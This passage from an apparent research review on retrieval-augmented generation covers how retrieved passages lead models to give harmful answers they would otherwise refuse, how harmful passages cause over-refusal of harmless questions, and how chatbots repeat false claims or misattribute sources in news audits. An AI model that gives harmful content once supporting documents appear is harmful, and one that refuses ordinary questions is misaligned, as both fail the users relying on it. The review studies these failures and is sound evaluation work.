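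Both replies are safe, but the second offers no protection if the next search finds the right page. The condition with the answer in the article tests safeguards better, because a refusal there can't be due to a missing answer, only to the harm. Llama and Phi still gave the harmful information about 41% of the time in that condition.

The sorting was automatic and approximate. Human annotators agreed with it on about 85% of a sample of 100 refusals. Most disagreements were over replies that began with a statement that the model lacked information but then gave an answer anyway. The annotators did not consider these replies refusals.

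### Why the two experiments disagree

In both experiments, documents containing a harmful answer made harmful replies more likely. The results differ on whether harmless documents generally have the same effect. In An and colleagues' experiment, safe documents raised the rate of harmful replies for nine of eleven models, although Claude's increase was tiny. In RAG-Safety-Bench, on-topic documents clearly raised it for only one of five models, and random documents lowered it for all five.

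Some of this may be due to what each team counted as harmless. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept only on-topic articles that did not even partly answer the question. An and colleagues removed a set of paragraphs only if both of their screening models found a harmful answer in it, so a paragraph with a useful fragment could still have passed as safe. Their search also picked the paragraphs that best matched the question, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser's newer experiment supplied the opening of each article, up to about 12,000 characters.

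The definitions of harm differed too. An and colleagues included tailored financial advice and unlicensed legal and medical advice, though they acknowledge that answering a legal question may be acceptable in a system built on legal documents. RAG-Safety-Bench omits this category because whether such advice is harmful depends so much on the situation. The omission can't explain the whole disagreement, since Llama 3 8B became less safe in all 16 categories.

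RAG-Safety-Bench counted a reply as harmful only if two of its three classifiers flagged it, which also made its judging stricter in some areas. ShieldGemma flagged fewer than 1% of replies about fraud and financial crime, while the other two flagged 15% to 23%. A reply on those subjects therefore almost always needed flags from both of the other classifiers to count as harmful.

The two experiments had no models in common, but a third tested Qwen2.5 7B, the exception in RAG-Safety-Bench. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) gave four models 919 questions from a benchmark that An and colleagues had also used. When the prompt included Wikipedia passages, the rate of harmful responses rose from 16.2% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 10.5% to 21.7% for the 14-billion-parameter version, and from 5.9% to 9.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model.

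Those figures come from tests that did not filter out passages containing harmful answers. Zhan and colleagues also tried removing unsafe documents from the search results of a Qwen2.5 7B agent they had trained to answer questions accurately. The harmful rate fell only from 32.4% to 31.7%. Unless the filter missed most of the unsafe documents, harmless ones must have been enough to keep the rate high.

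The three experiments most plausibly show that harmless documents on the topic weaken refusals in some models and have little effect in others. The evidence for weakened refusals is strongest for Qwen2.5 7B. The evidence about irrelevant documents is weaker. Indira Saravanan and Fraser take the results with random articles as a sign that a long context does not by itself make a model unsafe, but they did not match the length of the random articles to that of the on-topic ones. In the one full example they print, the random articles total about 8,300 characters and the on-topic ones about 33,900.

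Neither An and colleagues nor Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested frontier models from 2026. The earlier experiment's most capable commercial models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the later one, the researchers left out commercial models because sending them the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service, and they did not want to be banned. They invite people with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results. A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no comparable test of that year's frontier models.

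### Harmless questions with harmful pages

Harmful documents can also cause the opposite error, making a reader refuse a harmless question. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave models harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, in mixtures ranging from all harmless to all harmful. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. In a breakdown for an 8B Llama 3 model, refusals were much less common when all the passages were harmless and rose steeply as harmful ones were added.

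Some of these refusals may again have occurred because the reader could not answer. The prompt restricted readers to the passages, and a set of entirely harmful passages is unlikely to contain the answer to a harmless question. Maskey and colleagues counted direct and indirect refusals together and did not separate them by reason. Even so, the result makes the models harder to compare. Llama 3.1 8B was the second-safest reader in RAG-Safety-Bench, but part of that safety may come from a tendency to refuse whenever the documents look dangerous, whatever the user has asked.

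## Comparisons of several readers on the same evidence

A reader that often refuses to answer can look safer than it is, and rankings of readers on factual questions can be similarly misleading. A developer choosing a model wants to know which one best resists bad passages, but separate experiments seldom show this because their questions, passages and prompts differ. A few studies give many readers the same test, and some also change one part of it to see whether the comparison still holds.

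### What has to be the same

Readers are comparable only if they all receive identical passages. If each model runs its own searches, one may give more wrong answers because it wrote a poor query and got worse pages. Sharing the search results is not always enough, since software may summarise them separately for each reader or cut them to fit a model's length limit. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) examined eight papers on shortening retrieved passages. None gave enough detail to confirm that the readers it compared had received the same text.

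The instruction, the answer format and the judge also have to be the same for every reader. An instruction to use only the passages can help one family of models and hurt another, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues found with Qwen and Llama. In the experiment on Julius Erving's birthplace, the gap in wrong answers between Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 was 37 percentage points when the models chose from a list of options and 11 when they replied freely. In Mohammadi's pilot, the two judges disagreed on whether one reader was better than the other.

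### Which questions to divide by

Suppose readers A and B receive the same 100 questions. Without passages, A answers 70 correctly and B answers 40. Each question then comes with a passage that gives a false answer. A switches to the false answer on 21 of the 70 questions it had answered correctly, and B switches on 16 of its 40.

| Measure | Reader A | Reader B | Better reader |
|---|---|---|---|
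| Known answers lost, as a share of known questions | 21/70 = 0.30 | 16/40 = 0.40 | A |
| Known answers lost, as a share of all questions | 21/100 = 0.21 | 16/100 = 0.16 | B |
| Known answers kept | 49 | 24 | A |

A has the lower context bias but loses more correct answers, because it gets more questions right closed-book. If K is a reader's closed-book accuracy and b its context bias, the share of all questions lost is K × b, which is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for A and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 for B. Both denominators are valid. Context bias measures how often a reader loses an answer it had right closed-book, while the share of all questions measures how much the passages harm a system that could have worked without them. Someone who only wants correct answers would choose A whichever measure is used, since it still gets 49 of its known questions right, against 24 for B.

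Context bias has its own weakness, because A's rate covers 70 questions and B's covers 40. If A knows all 40 of B's questions, anywhere from none to all of A's 21 errors could be on those 40, so its rate on the shared questions could be anything from 0 to 0.53. Scoring both readers only on questions that both know removes this ambiguity but concentrates the test on well-known facts. The samples are also small, so the 95% interval for the difference between 0.30 and 0.40 runs from about −0.09 to 0.29 if the two sets of questions are treated as independent.

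### Three measures of robustness

*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of all questions as its measure. The researchers, from Bloomberg and the University of Michigan, drew 1,500 questions from three public datasets and retrieved passages from Wikipedia with two search methods. They tested eleven models, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each model 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 passages at a time, in the retriever's order, in reverse and shuffled. Another Llama model marked each answer right or wrong.

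They computed three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the closed-book answer.
- Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which the answer is at least as good as with every smaller number of passages.
- Retrieval order robustness is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the marks across the three orders.

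With right-or-wrong marks, a case fails the no-degradation test only if the reader was right without passages and wrong with them. The no-degradation rate is therefore 1 minus the share of all questions lost this way. It would be 0.79 for reader A and 0.84 for reader B. The order score is 1 when all three orders give the same mark and about 0.06 when one differs, so it is close to the share of cases in which order made no difference.

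The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product). A single weak score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a geometric mean of about 0.77.

Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini passed 90%. Accuracy generally rose with model size, but robustness did not. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had a higher overall score than the 70-billion one, mostly because its no-degradation rate was higher. Cao and colleagues explain this as in the example of A and B: larger models know more answers, so retrieval can turn more of their answers wrong. Their result does not show that the larger Llama is more easily misled on questions it can already answer. Testing that would require counting only the questions each model answered correctly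 without retrieval.

A reader that got every question wrong, with and without passages, would score 1 on all three measures. The scores can therefore be interpreted only alongside accuracy, and they are most useful for comparing models that are about equally accurate. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate as GPT-4o and o3-mini but less robust.

A model can also have a high average score while losing many answers it got right closed-book. Mistral Large was right closed-book but not with passages on about 14% of the questions. For a model that scored 60% closed-book, that would be 23% of its correct answers. Mistral Large beat o3-mini without passages, but with passages it fell behind o3-mini and below its own closed-book score. If neither model had lost any of its correct closed-book answers, both would have gained about 12 points.

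Cao and colleagues present their results as more reassuring than those from artificial passages, and this is true for ordinary searches of Wikipedia. But these searches return few planted falsehoods, so the losses probably come mostly from distractors and long prompts. The readers also did not receive quite the same evidence at the largest sizes, because the software dropped the lowest-ranked passages when a prompt exceeded a model's limit.

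### The closest paper and the hedged answer

A reader can also mislead without stating a false answer. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked six current systems whether anyone had already studied a research question. The systems were GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Each gave an ordinary answer and, in a separate session, a plain yes or no.

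Two other AI models sorted the ordinary answers into "studied", "open" and "hedged". A hedged answer calls the question partly studied, calls it open but describes earlier work as having done most of it, or leaves its status unclear. One such answer began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When asked for a yes or no on the same evidence, the same model had judged the question unstudied. Hedging here makes a new question look already studied, which could lead a researcher to drop it, so it is not the caution that thin evidence calls for.

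To find out what causes hedging, Zyskind took 40 questions that published papers had answered and changed one or two essential parts of each, such as the method or the setting, so that no known paper answered the new version. For each new question, every system received the paper that answered the original question and the same three papers on the general topic. In a second run, another paper on the topic replaced the one that answered the original question, and average hedging fell from 61% to 33%, but the systems differed greatly.

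The second column of results comes from 40 questions drawn from conference papers that appeared after the models were trained. On these questions, Zyskind compared removing the most closely related paper from a longer list with removing a less related one.

| System | Change in hedging when another paper replaced the original | Change from removing the closest paper instead of a less related one |
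|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −52 points | −17.5 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | about −50 points | −27.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | about −50 points | −2.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −12 points | −12.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | −5 points | −5 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2 points | −5 points |

In the first column, the closest paper sways OpenAI's models far more than Anthropic's. Some of this difference may reflect which papers the models already remembered rather than how easily a paper sways them, because the Anthropic systems remembered most of the papers that Zyskind removed. Across all six systems, replacing the original paper cut hedging by 47 points when the model did not remember it and by only 14 when it did. A model could still remember a paper that was missing from its prompt, so the comparison context was not really the same for every reader.

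Part of the shift may also be justified. Astra's hedging fell by 80 points on questions with one changed part but by 25 on those with two. Its hedges therefore depended most on the original paper when that paper came closest to answering the question, and "partly studied" fairly describes some of those cases. This justification is limited, because in its separate judgments Astra classified only 5% of the questions as studied, with or without the original paper.

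Luna was among the most affected systems in the first test and the least affected in the second, so a ranking from one test may not hold in another. The tests used different questions and left different numbers of related papers, and the intervals in the second are wide (from −20 to +15 points for Luna). Repeating the same prompt with the full list of papers also changed the average hedging rate by 6.7 points, more than the second test's estimates for three of the systems.

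Giving every system the same list also changed the result of an earlier comparison, in which the systems had searched for themselves. In that comparison, Astra plainly stated that a question was open in 8% of its answers to the conference questions, and Fable did so in 35%. When both received the papers that Astra had found, the rates were 30% and 38%. Astra had already retrieved these papers, so its 22-point increase probably came from receiving them as a list of abstracts, without live search.

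The wording of the request also affects the comparison. Zyskind defines a reporting gap as the share of questions a system judges unstudied minus the share its ordinary answers plainly describe as open. With the standard wording and live search, this gap was 87 to 90 points for Astra and 30 to 49 for Sonnet, depending on the questions. When the request was "Is this research question novel?", the gap was 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. Sonnet therefore appears much clearer than Astra with the standard wording, but its advantage is far smaller with the second.

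### Compressed evidence

Many systems shorten passages before passing them to the reader, to save money or remove distractors. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested whether shortening preserves the differences between readers. They compressed the evidence for each question once, gave every reader the same compressed text, and compared the results with those from the uncompressed passages.

On 500 questions from HotpotQA, with uncompressed passages, the best of 20 readers was 31.8 points more accurate than the worst. With text from a compressor called RECOMP, the same two readers were only 7.8 points apart. The weaker reader gained 23.8 points and the stronger one lost 0.2. The researchers call the surviving share of the gap its retention:

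retention = gap with compressed text / gap with raw text = 7.8 / 31.8 ≈ 0.25

The 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.38. The result depends on the compressor. EXIT, which selects sentences from the passages, kept 84% of the gap on the same questions and readers. One set of summaries raised average accuracy by 13.6 points but kept only 18% of the gap between the best and worst of nine readers, so higher average accuracy does not guarantee better retention.

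Compression also changed how the readers ranked. Panthi and Abdelfattah repeatedly split the questions in half, found pairs of readers at least five points apart on one half, and checked whether their order reversed on the other. With raw passages, 1.5% of HotpotQA pairs reversed in a typical split. Compression added 16.7 points to that rate. Much of the increase follows from the smaller gaps, since readers with similar scores can easily swap places by chance. A simulation in which compression affected every reader alike reproduced most of the increase on HotpotQA but only about half of it on MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions. Some pairs also stayed reversed on both halves more often than the simulation could explain.

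These results measure accuracy, which is related to suggestibility but not the same. Compression turned 19.1% of all the HotpotQA answers from wrong to right, and 35.7% of the answers that had been right into wrong ones. A compressor that removes distractors would most help the readers that distractors mislead, and so would hide a difference between readers that would return with uncompressed passages. Panthi and Abdelfattah did not test this explanation. For a developer who will always use one compressor, the compressed score is still the right one for choosing a system, but it is a poor guide to how the reader would behave under other conditions.

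### Answer formats and layouts

The best test so far found no clear sign that changing the answer format upsets a comparison. Du (2026), in *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?*, compared a keyword search with a method that reordered the same candidates using a neural network. Four small readers had to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted a claim. Du tested eight answer formats, made by swapping the meanings of the two labels, replacing A and B with X and Y, and reversing the order of the options.

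Du fixed the thresholds before running the readers. None of the six main combinations of reader and dataset gave firm evidence that the format changed one search method's advantage by more than 1.5 points or reversed which method was better. But five of the six were too imprecise to rule out such effects. For Qwen2.5 3B on one dataset, the neural method led by 4.0 points on average. The typical variation between formats was 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.7, so the variation could be trivial or larger than the advantage.

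This experiment compared search methods, not readers, and tested only small changes, so it cannot show whether a change of format would alter the rankings of readers. Du scored the probability each model assigned to the permitted labels. When the models wrote a short answer instead, their answers disagreed with that score in up to 79.4% of cases. The 79.4% came from Mistral 7B, which also wrote invalid replies 79.3% of the time in its worst setting, so most of the disagreement was probably a failure to follow the format.

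The layout of the passages has clearer effects. In *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) kept the same passages but moved those needed for the answer to the front. One task was to name the lead character in the sitcom *Get Smart*. When the needed passages were scattered among distractors, the reader answered "Agent 99", another character. When they came first, a matched reader correctly answered "Maxwell Smart".

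Liao and colleagues found that putting the needed passages first helped every reader they tested on three datasets, but by different amounts. On MuSiQue, the gain across six readers ranged from 0.07 to 0.16 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap between an answer and the reference. The readers had different amounts of training data, so the range does not reflect differences between the models alone, and the paper does not report that any ranking changed. Still, the uneven gains suggest that a test with only one passage order could overstate or understate the difference between two readers.

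Most of these readers had extra training on the layout used in their test, and that made them depend on it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the needed passages placed first scored 0.651 on MuSiQue in that layout but 0.296 in the original order. The version trained on the original order scored 0.581 there, so someone testing only that order would conclude that the first version was a much worse reader. Even without extra training, the same Qwen model scored higher with the needed passages first (0.450) than in the original order (0.353), so training is not the only cause of the dependence.

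The order of search results raises the same problem, although no real retriever can identify exactly which passages are needed. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the top-ranked passage first, while the other models did best with it last, next to the question. A test that used only one order would favour one of these groups.

### When refusing raises the score

Two set-ups can also appear equally good because their errors cancel out. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, gave five readers 50 questions about research papers, 38 with an answer and 12 without. The evidence always came from the same eleven papers. In one condition the reader received all eleven in full, and in the others it received three paragraphs that a search had selected. The table shows an automated judge's scores on the questions with an answer.

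| Reader | Full papers | Three paragraphs | Three paragraphs with each paper's title and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 |

On the 38 questions that had an answer, every reader did better with full papers than with retrieved paragraphs. Over all 50 questions, the two approaches seemed about equal because readers refused more often with retrieved paragraphs. They declined 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% with full papers, but the same tendency earned them credit on the 12 questions that had no answer. GPT-5.5 got five more answerable questions right with full papers, so five more correct refusals with retrieved paragraphs would have been enough to cancel that lead.

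The search may have missed the right paragraph, so a high refusal rate here does not necessarily indicate a fault in the reader. A single score for all the questions would change with the share that are unanswerable.

In the same table, Claude Opus scored lowest with bare paragraphs and highest once the titles and abstracts were restored, while Sonnet went from first to last. With only 38 questions, Sonnet's lead was one and a half questions and Opus's was three and a half, so chance could explain the reversal. But a buyer who saw only one of those columns would not know that the ranking might change.

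The choice of denominator matters in another test by Banerjee and colleagues. They hid two sentences in a long text that the reader had to combine, and in one version the second sentence contradicted common knowledge. As in FaithEval, an answer counted as correct if it followed the text. The contradiction lowered GLM-5.2's score from 79% to 72% and that of a smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, from 12% to 5%. Both fell by seven points, but Nemotron lost more than half of its original score and GLM less than a tenth. Nemotron failed most of the time even without the contradiction, so its low score doesn't show that it sensibly rejected a false statement.

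### A trait of the model or of the whole set-up

One way to state the question is to divide a reader's measured suggestibility into parts. For reader r in set-up s,

S(r, s) = m + α(r) + β(s) + γ(r, s)

Here m is the average over all readers and set-ups. The term α(r) is how far reader r usually differs from that average, and β(s) is how far set-up s raises or lowers every reader alike. The remainder is γ(r, s), which includes effects such as that of an instruction that protects one model but not another. Suggestibility is a stable trait if differences in α are large compared with γ. Changes in β alone would not change the ranking of readers, even if they moved every score by 50 points.

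Experiments described earlier give direct evidence that γ can be large. When Zhu and colleagues put "Instruction:" before a wrong answer, GPT-5.5 adopted it 10 points more often than Llama 3 8B. When they used "Example:" on the same 500 questions, GPT-5.5 adopted it 21 points less often than Llama 3 8B. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Llama 4 Maverick was the most resistant of five models to a bare false sentence, but the second most suggestible when the prompt told the models to rely on their own knowledge. In ClashEval's table, Claude Opus had about half the context bias of GPT-4o, but that result is also for one prompt and one way of making errors.

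Model size is no more reliable a guide. Larger models refused defective questions more accurately in two of three families in RefusalBench, and groups of documents moved them less in Naphade's experiments. But when Zyskind gave 22 models identical papers, the more capable ones had larger reporting gaps (rank correlation 0.81), even though they judged the questions more accurately. A more capable model may notice more of the overlap with earlier work and then give it too much space in its answer.

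Some differences between readers persist when the passages change. Panthi and Abdelfattah changed the search method for twelve readers, which replaced 46% of the candidate passages. The gap between the best and worst readers was still 92% as large, and none of 43 clearly separated pairs changed order. This study also measured accuracy, which depends on general reading ability as well as resistance to bad evidence.

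On present evidence, suggestibility is best treated as a property of the model and the set-up together. Models do seem to differ in general, but no study here estimates how much of a difference in context bias would remain if the instruction, layout and type of false passage changed. Estimating this would require testing every reader on every combination of the three, using questions that all the readers can answer closed-book. Until that is done, a developer choosing between two readers can learn more from a small test with the system's own prompt and passages than from a published ranking.

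## Observations of real search results and deployed assistants

Experimenters wrote, altered or hand-picked most of the passages in the experiments described so far, so those experiments may overstate how suggestible readers are when given ordinary search results. Three datasets test readers on real web text. Journalists and monitoring organisations have also audited products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The datasets record the text the reader received, while the audits mostly score the product's answer.

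### Real pages and synthetic passages

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built the DRUID dataset from 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had assessed. For each claim they collected up to five pieces of evidence. One was the fact-checker's summary, and the others were the paragraphs from Google and Bing results that a ranking model had placed highest. Two paid annotators judged whether each of the 5,490 pieces supported the claim, refuted it or did not settle it.

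Half of the automatically retrieved pieces of evidence took no clear position or had too little information. The two synthetic datasets used for comparison, CounterFact and ConflictQA, contain no such evidence. Experiments with distractors and missing evidence may therefore be closer to everyday use than those that plant a false answer.

Real evidence also contradicted the model's memory less often. Llama 3.1 8B's closed-book verdict conflicted with 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58% of the supporting evidence in DRUID. The DRUID rate is too high to fit Hagström and colleagues' description of such conflicts as rare in retrieved data, although that rate leaves out all the evidence without a clear position.

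To measure how far evidence moved a model, they compared its probabilities for the verdicts "True", "False" and "None" with and without the evidence. For verdict t, claim C and evidence E, the change is

Δ(t) = [P(t | C, E) − P(t | C)] / [1 − P(t | C)] if the probability rises

Δ(t) = [P(t | C, E) − P(t | C)] / P(t | C) if it falls

Each change is a share of the largest change possible in that direction. The final score, ACU, is the average of the three changes after reversing the sign for the two verdicts that do not match the evidence. Suppose supporting evidence moves "True" from 0.20 to 0.60, "False" from 0.70 to 0.35 and "None" from 0.10 to 0.05. The changes are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the ACU is 0.5. A negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

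On the synthetic datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and often moved away from refuting evidence. On DRUID, they rarely moved away from it, and supporting evidence had a weaker effect. The synthetic tests had exaggerated both the influence of supporting evidence and the models' resistance to refuting evidence. One likely reason is that language models wrote ConflictQA's claims and some of its evidence, and models tend to follow text that resembles what they have memorised.

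ACU does not measure whether a page is true, so a reader that follows a false page scores well. DRUID is therefore evidence that synthetic tests distort context-following, but it does not measure how often real pages mislead a reader. The two readers it tests are also small, old models.

DRUID also seems to contradict Wan and colleagues' finding that readers favour paragraphs that closely fit the question. The similarity between claim and evidence barely predicted how much the evidence swayed the models. However, DRUID keeps only the top-ranked paragraphs, so it may contain too few poor matches to reveal an effect. The kind of source mattered more, as both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site, perhaps because those articles address the claim directly.

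Search results can also disagree with each other. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) ran Google searches for 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous. Paid workers read up to ten result snippets for each question, and for about a quarter of the questions, the snippets led to different answers. For the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, the results suggested 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

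Only one worker judged each question, so the 25% figure is approximate. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, Cohen's kappa for agreement on whether there was a conflict was 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing the majority answer would often not settle a conflict, because at least half the snippets supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicting questions.

GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 Medium scored 11 to 14 points lower in F1, a measure of word overlap, when the snippets conflicted. But the questions with conflicting snippets were not the same as those without, and "how" questions produced conflicts about twice as often as "who" questions. Some of the gap may be due to the conflicting questions being harder, but no closed-book test was run to check this.

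### Reddit posts and political claims

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on a dataset called RAGuard. It contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated true or false, and 16,331 Reddit posts found by searching for keywords from the claims. The models classified each claim with posts and, as a closed-book test, without them. The prompt warned that the posts might be unrelated or wrong.

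| Reader | No posts | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Only posts labelled misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
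| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
| OLMo 1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 44.0% |

Every model was less accurate with retrieved posts than without them. The average loss was 3.4 percentage points with one post and 4.6 with five, though o4-mini lost less than one point and DeepSeek R1 lost 12 with five. Since the task allowed only "true" or "false", an abstention would have counted as wrong.

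The last column shows a far larger average loss of 28 points, much of it due to how the posts were selected. GPT-4 classified each claim using one post at a time, and Zeng and colleagues labelled a post misleading if the verdict was wrong. They did not check whether GPT-4 would have been wrong without the post. Only 788 claims had a misleading post, and these may be harder than average, whereas the closed-book column covers all the claims. The columns for retrieved posts are a better guide to an ordinary search, at least of Reddit.

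Some of the misleading posts were not false. One discussed a period around the start of the COVID pandemic, while the claim was about 2010, and the model treated the two as contradictory. This is the out-of-scope error that MisleadQA tests. Four people also judged a sample of 64 claims. The two with little political knowledge did better when they had the posts, and the two experts were about as accurate with or without them. Four people are too few to support a general comparison with models.

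### False news claims in NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has tested leading chatbots since July 2024. Its standard audit takes ten false claims currently spreading online and gives each chatbot three prompts about each claim, so an audit of ten chatbots produces 300 replies. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the "innocent" prompt comes from a neutral user, the "leading" prompt from a user who already believes the claim, and the "malign" prompt from someone who wants to spread it.

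In the best-known result, from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of chatbot replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, while the share that declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, saying that chatbots that used to cite a training cutoff now look for an answer and treat unreliable pages as credible.

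That trend is less clear when other months are included. The table adds figures from NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*, the first audit, NewsGuard's *November 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes replies in which the chatbot declined to answer.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked | Repeated, as a share of replies that did not decline |
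|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The rate of false replies fell by a third from July to July, then rose by 15 points in a single month. Each audit uses just ten new claims, so one claim that fooled every chatbot under every prompt would add ten points. Refusals fell much more steadily, which agrees with the drop in abstention that Joren and colleagues found when they added retrieval in the laboratory.

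Some of the extra answers were good, since the share of replies that debunked the claim rose from 51% to 65% between the two Augusts. The chatbots also improved on NewsGuard's broader measure, which counts declining to answer as a failure. That failure rate fell from 49% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025). Which measure is better depends on the prompt. A chatbot that refuses to write propaganda for a malign user has behaved well, and one that writes it may have been following the request, not misled by a retrieved page.

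Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies had updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts instead of declining, in addition to giving them web search, and that both changes made answers more useful in some cases. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), Perplexity's rate of false replies rose from zero to 46%. Gaining web search cannot explain that rise, because Perplexity was already a search-based service in 2024. Claude had the lowest rate at 10%, and Gemini's was 17%, but each product's figure comes from only about 30 replies.

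The rate was lower in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), where eleven chatbots repeated false claims in just over 28% of replies. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because its data are used to tune and safeguard AI models. After an earlier NewsGuard audit in which chatbots repeated Russian disinformation, a human rights group invited ten AI companies to respond. None did, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*.

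For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare six chatbots with traditional search engines on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. One question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a site that Russia had shelled. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. They left false narratives unchallenged less often than traditional search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than those results.

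### Which part of the product failed

An audit cannot usually determine why a product repeated a falsehood. Let d be the share of prompts it declines. Among the rest, let r be the share for which the retriever supplies a page with the false claim, b the rate at which the reader then repeats it, and e the rate at which it repeats the claim without such a page. The share of all replies that repeat the claim is

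F = (1 − d) × [r × b + (1 − r) × e]

NewsGuard's published totals give F and d, but suggestibility depends on the difference between b and e. Suppose two products never decline and never repeat a claim they have not retrieved. One retrieves false pages for 70% of prompts and repeats the false claim in half of those cases. The other retrieves them for 35% of prompts and repeats the claim every time. Both score 35%, although the second has a more suggestible reader. A single product's score could also rise from 18% to 35% with no change in its reader, if its retriever started finding worse pages or the company stopped it from declining.

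Two further NewsGuard audits show how much these other parts can matter. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive, which gives them a high d but doesn't show how they weigh evidence.

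In the other audit, NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots on the same ten pro-China claims in Mandarin and English, and found that Mandarin speakers were more likely to receive the false version. This is closer to a paired design because the claims and products were the same in both languages. But a question in Mandarin probably retrieves different pages, and the reader may also handle the two languages differently, so the cause remains uncertain. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an academic audit of six chatbots that also found large regional differences in accuracy on emerging news and a reliance on distinct sets of sources.

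Even repeating an audit later would not isolate the reader's effect. NewsGuard warns that a replication weeks later will probably give different results, partly because chatbots begin to cite new debunks published online. To measure the reader's effect, an auditor would have to save the pages behind each answer, then rerun the same model on the prompt with and without them.

### Sourcing errors in news answers

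The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news in 14 languages.

The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of assistants' responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of responses, and included cases where an assistant attributed a false claim to a broadcaster that had not made it. *Study*, a news summary by The Sofia Globe, reports that 20% of responses had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

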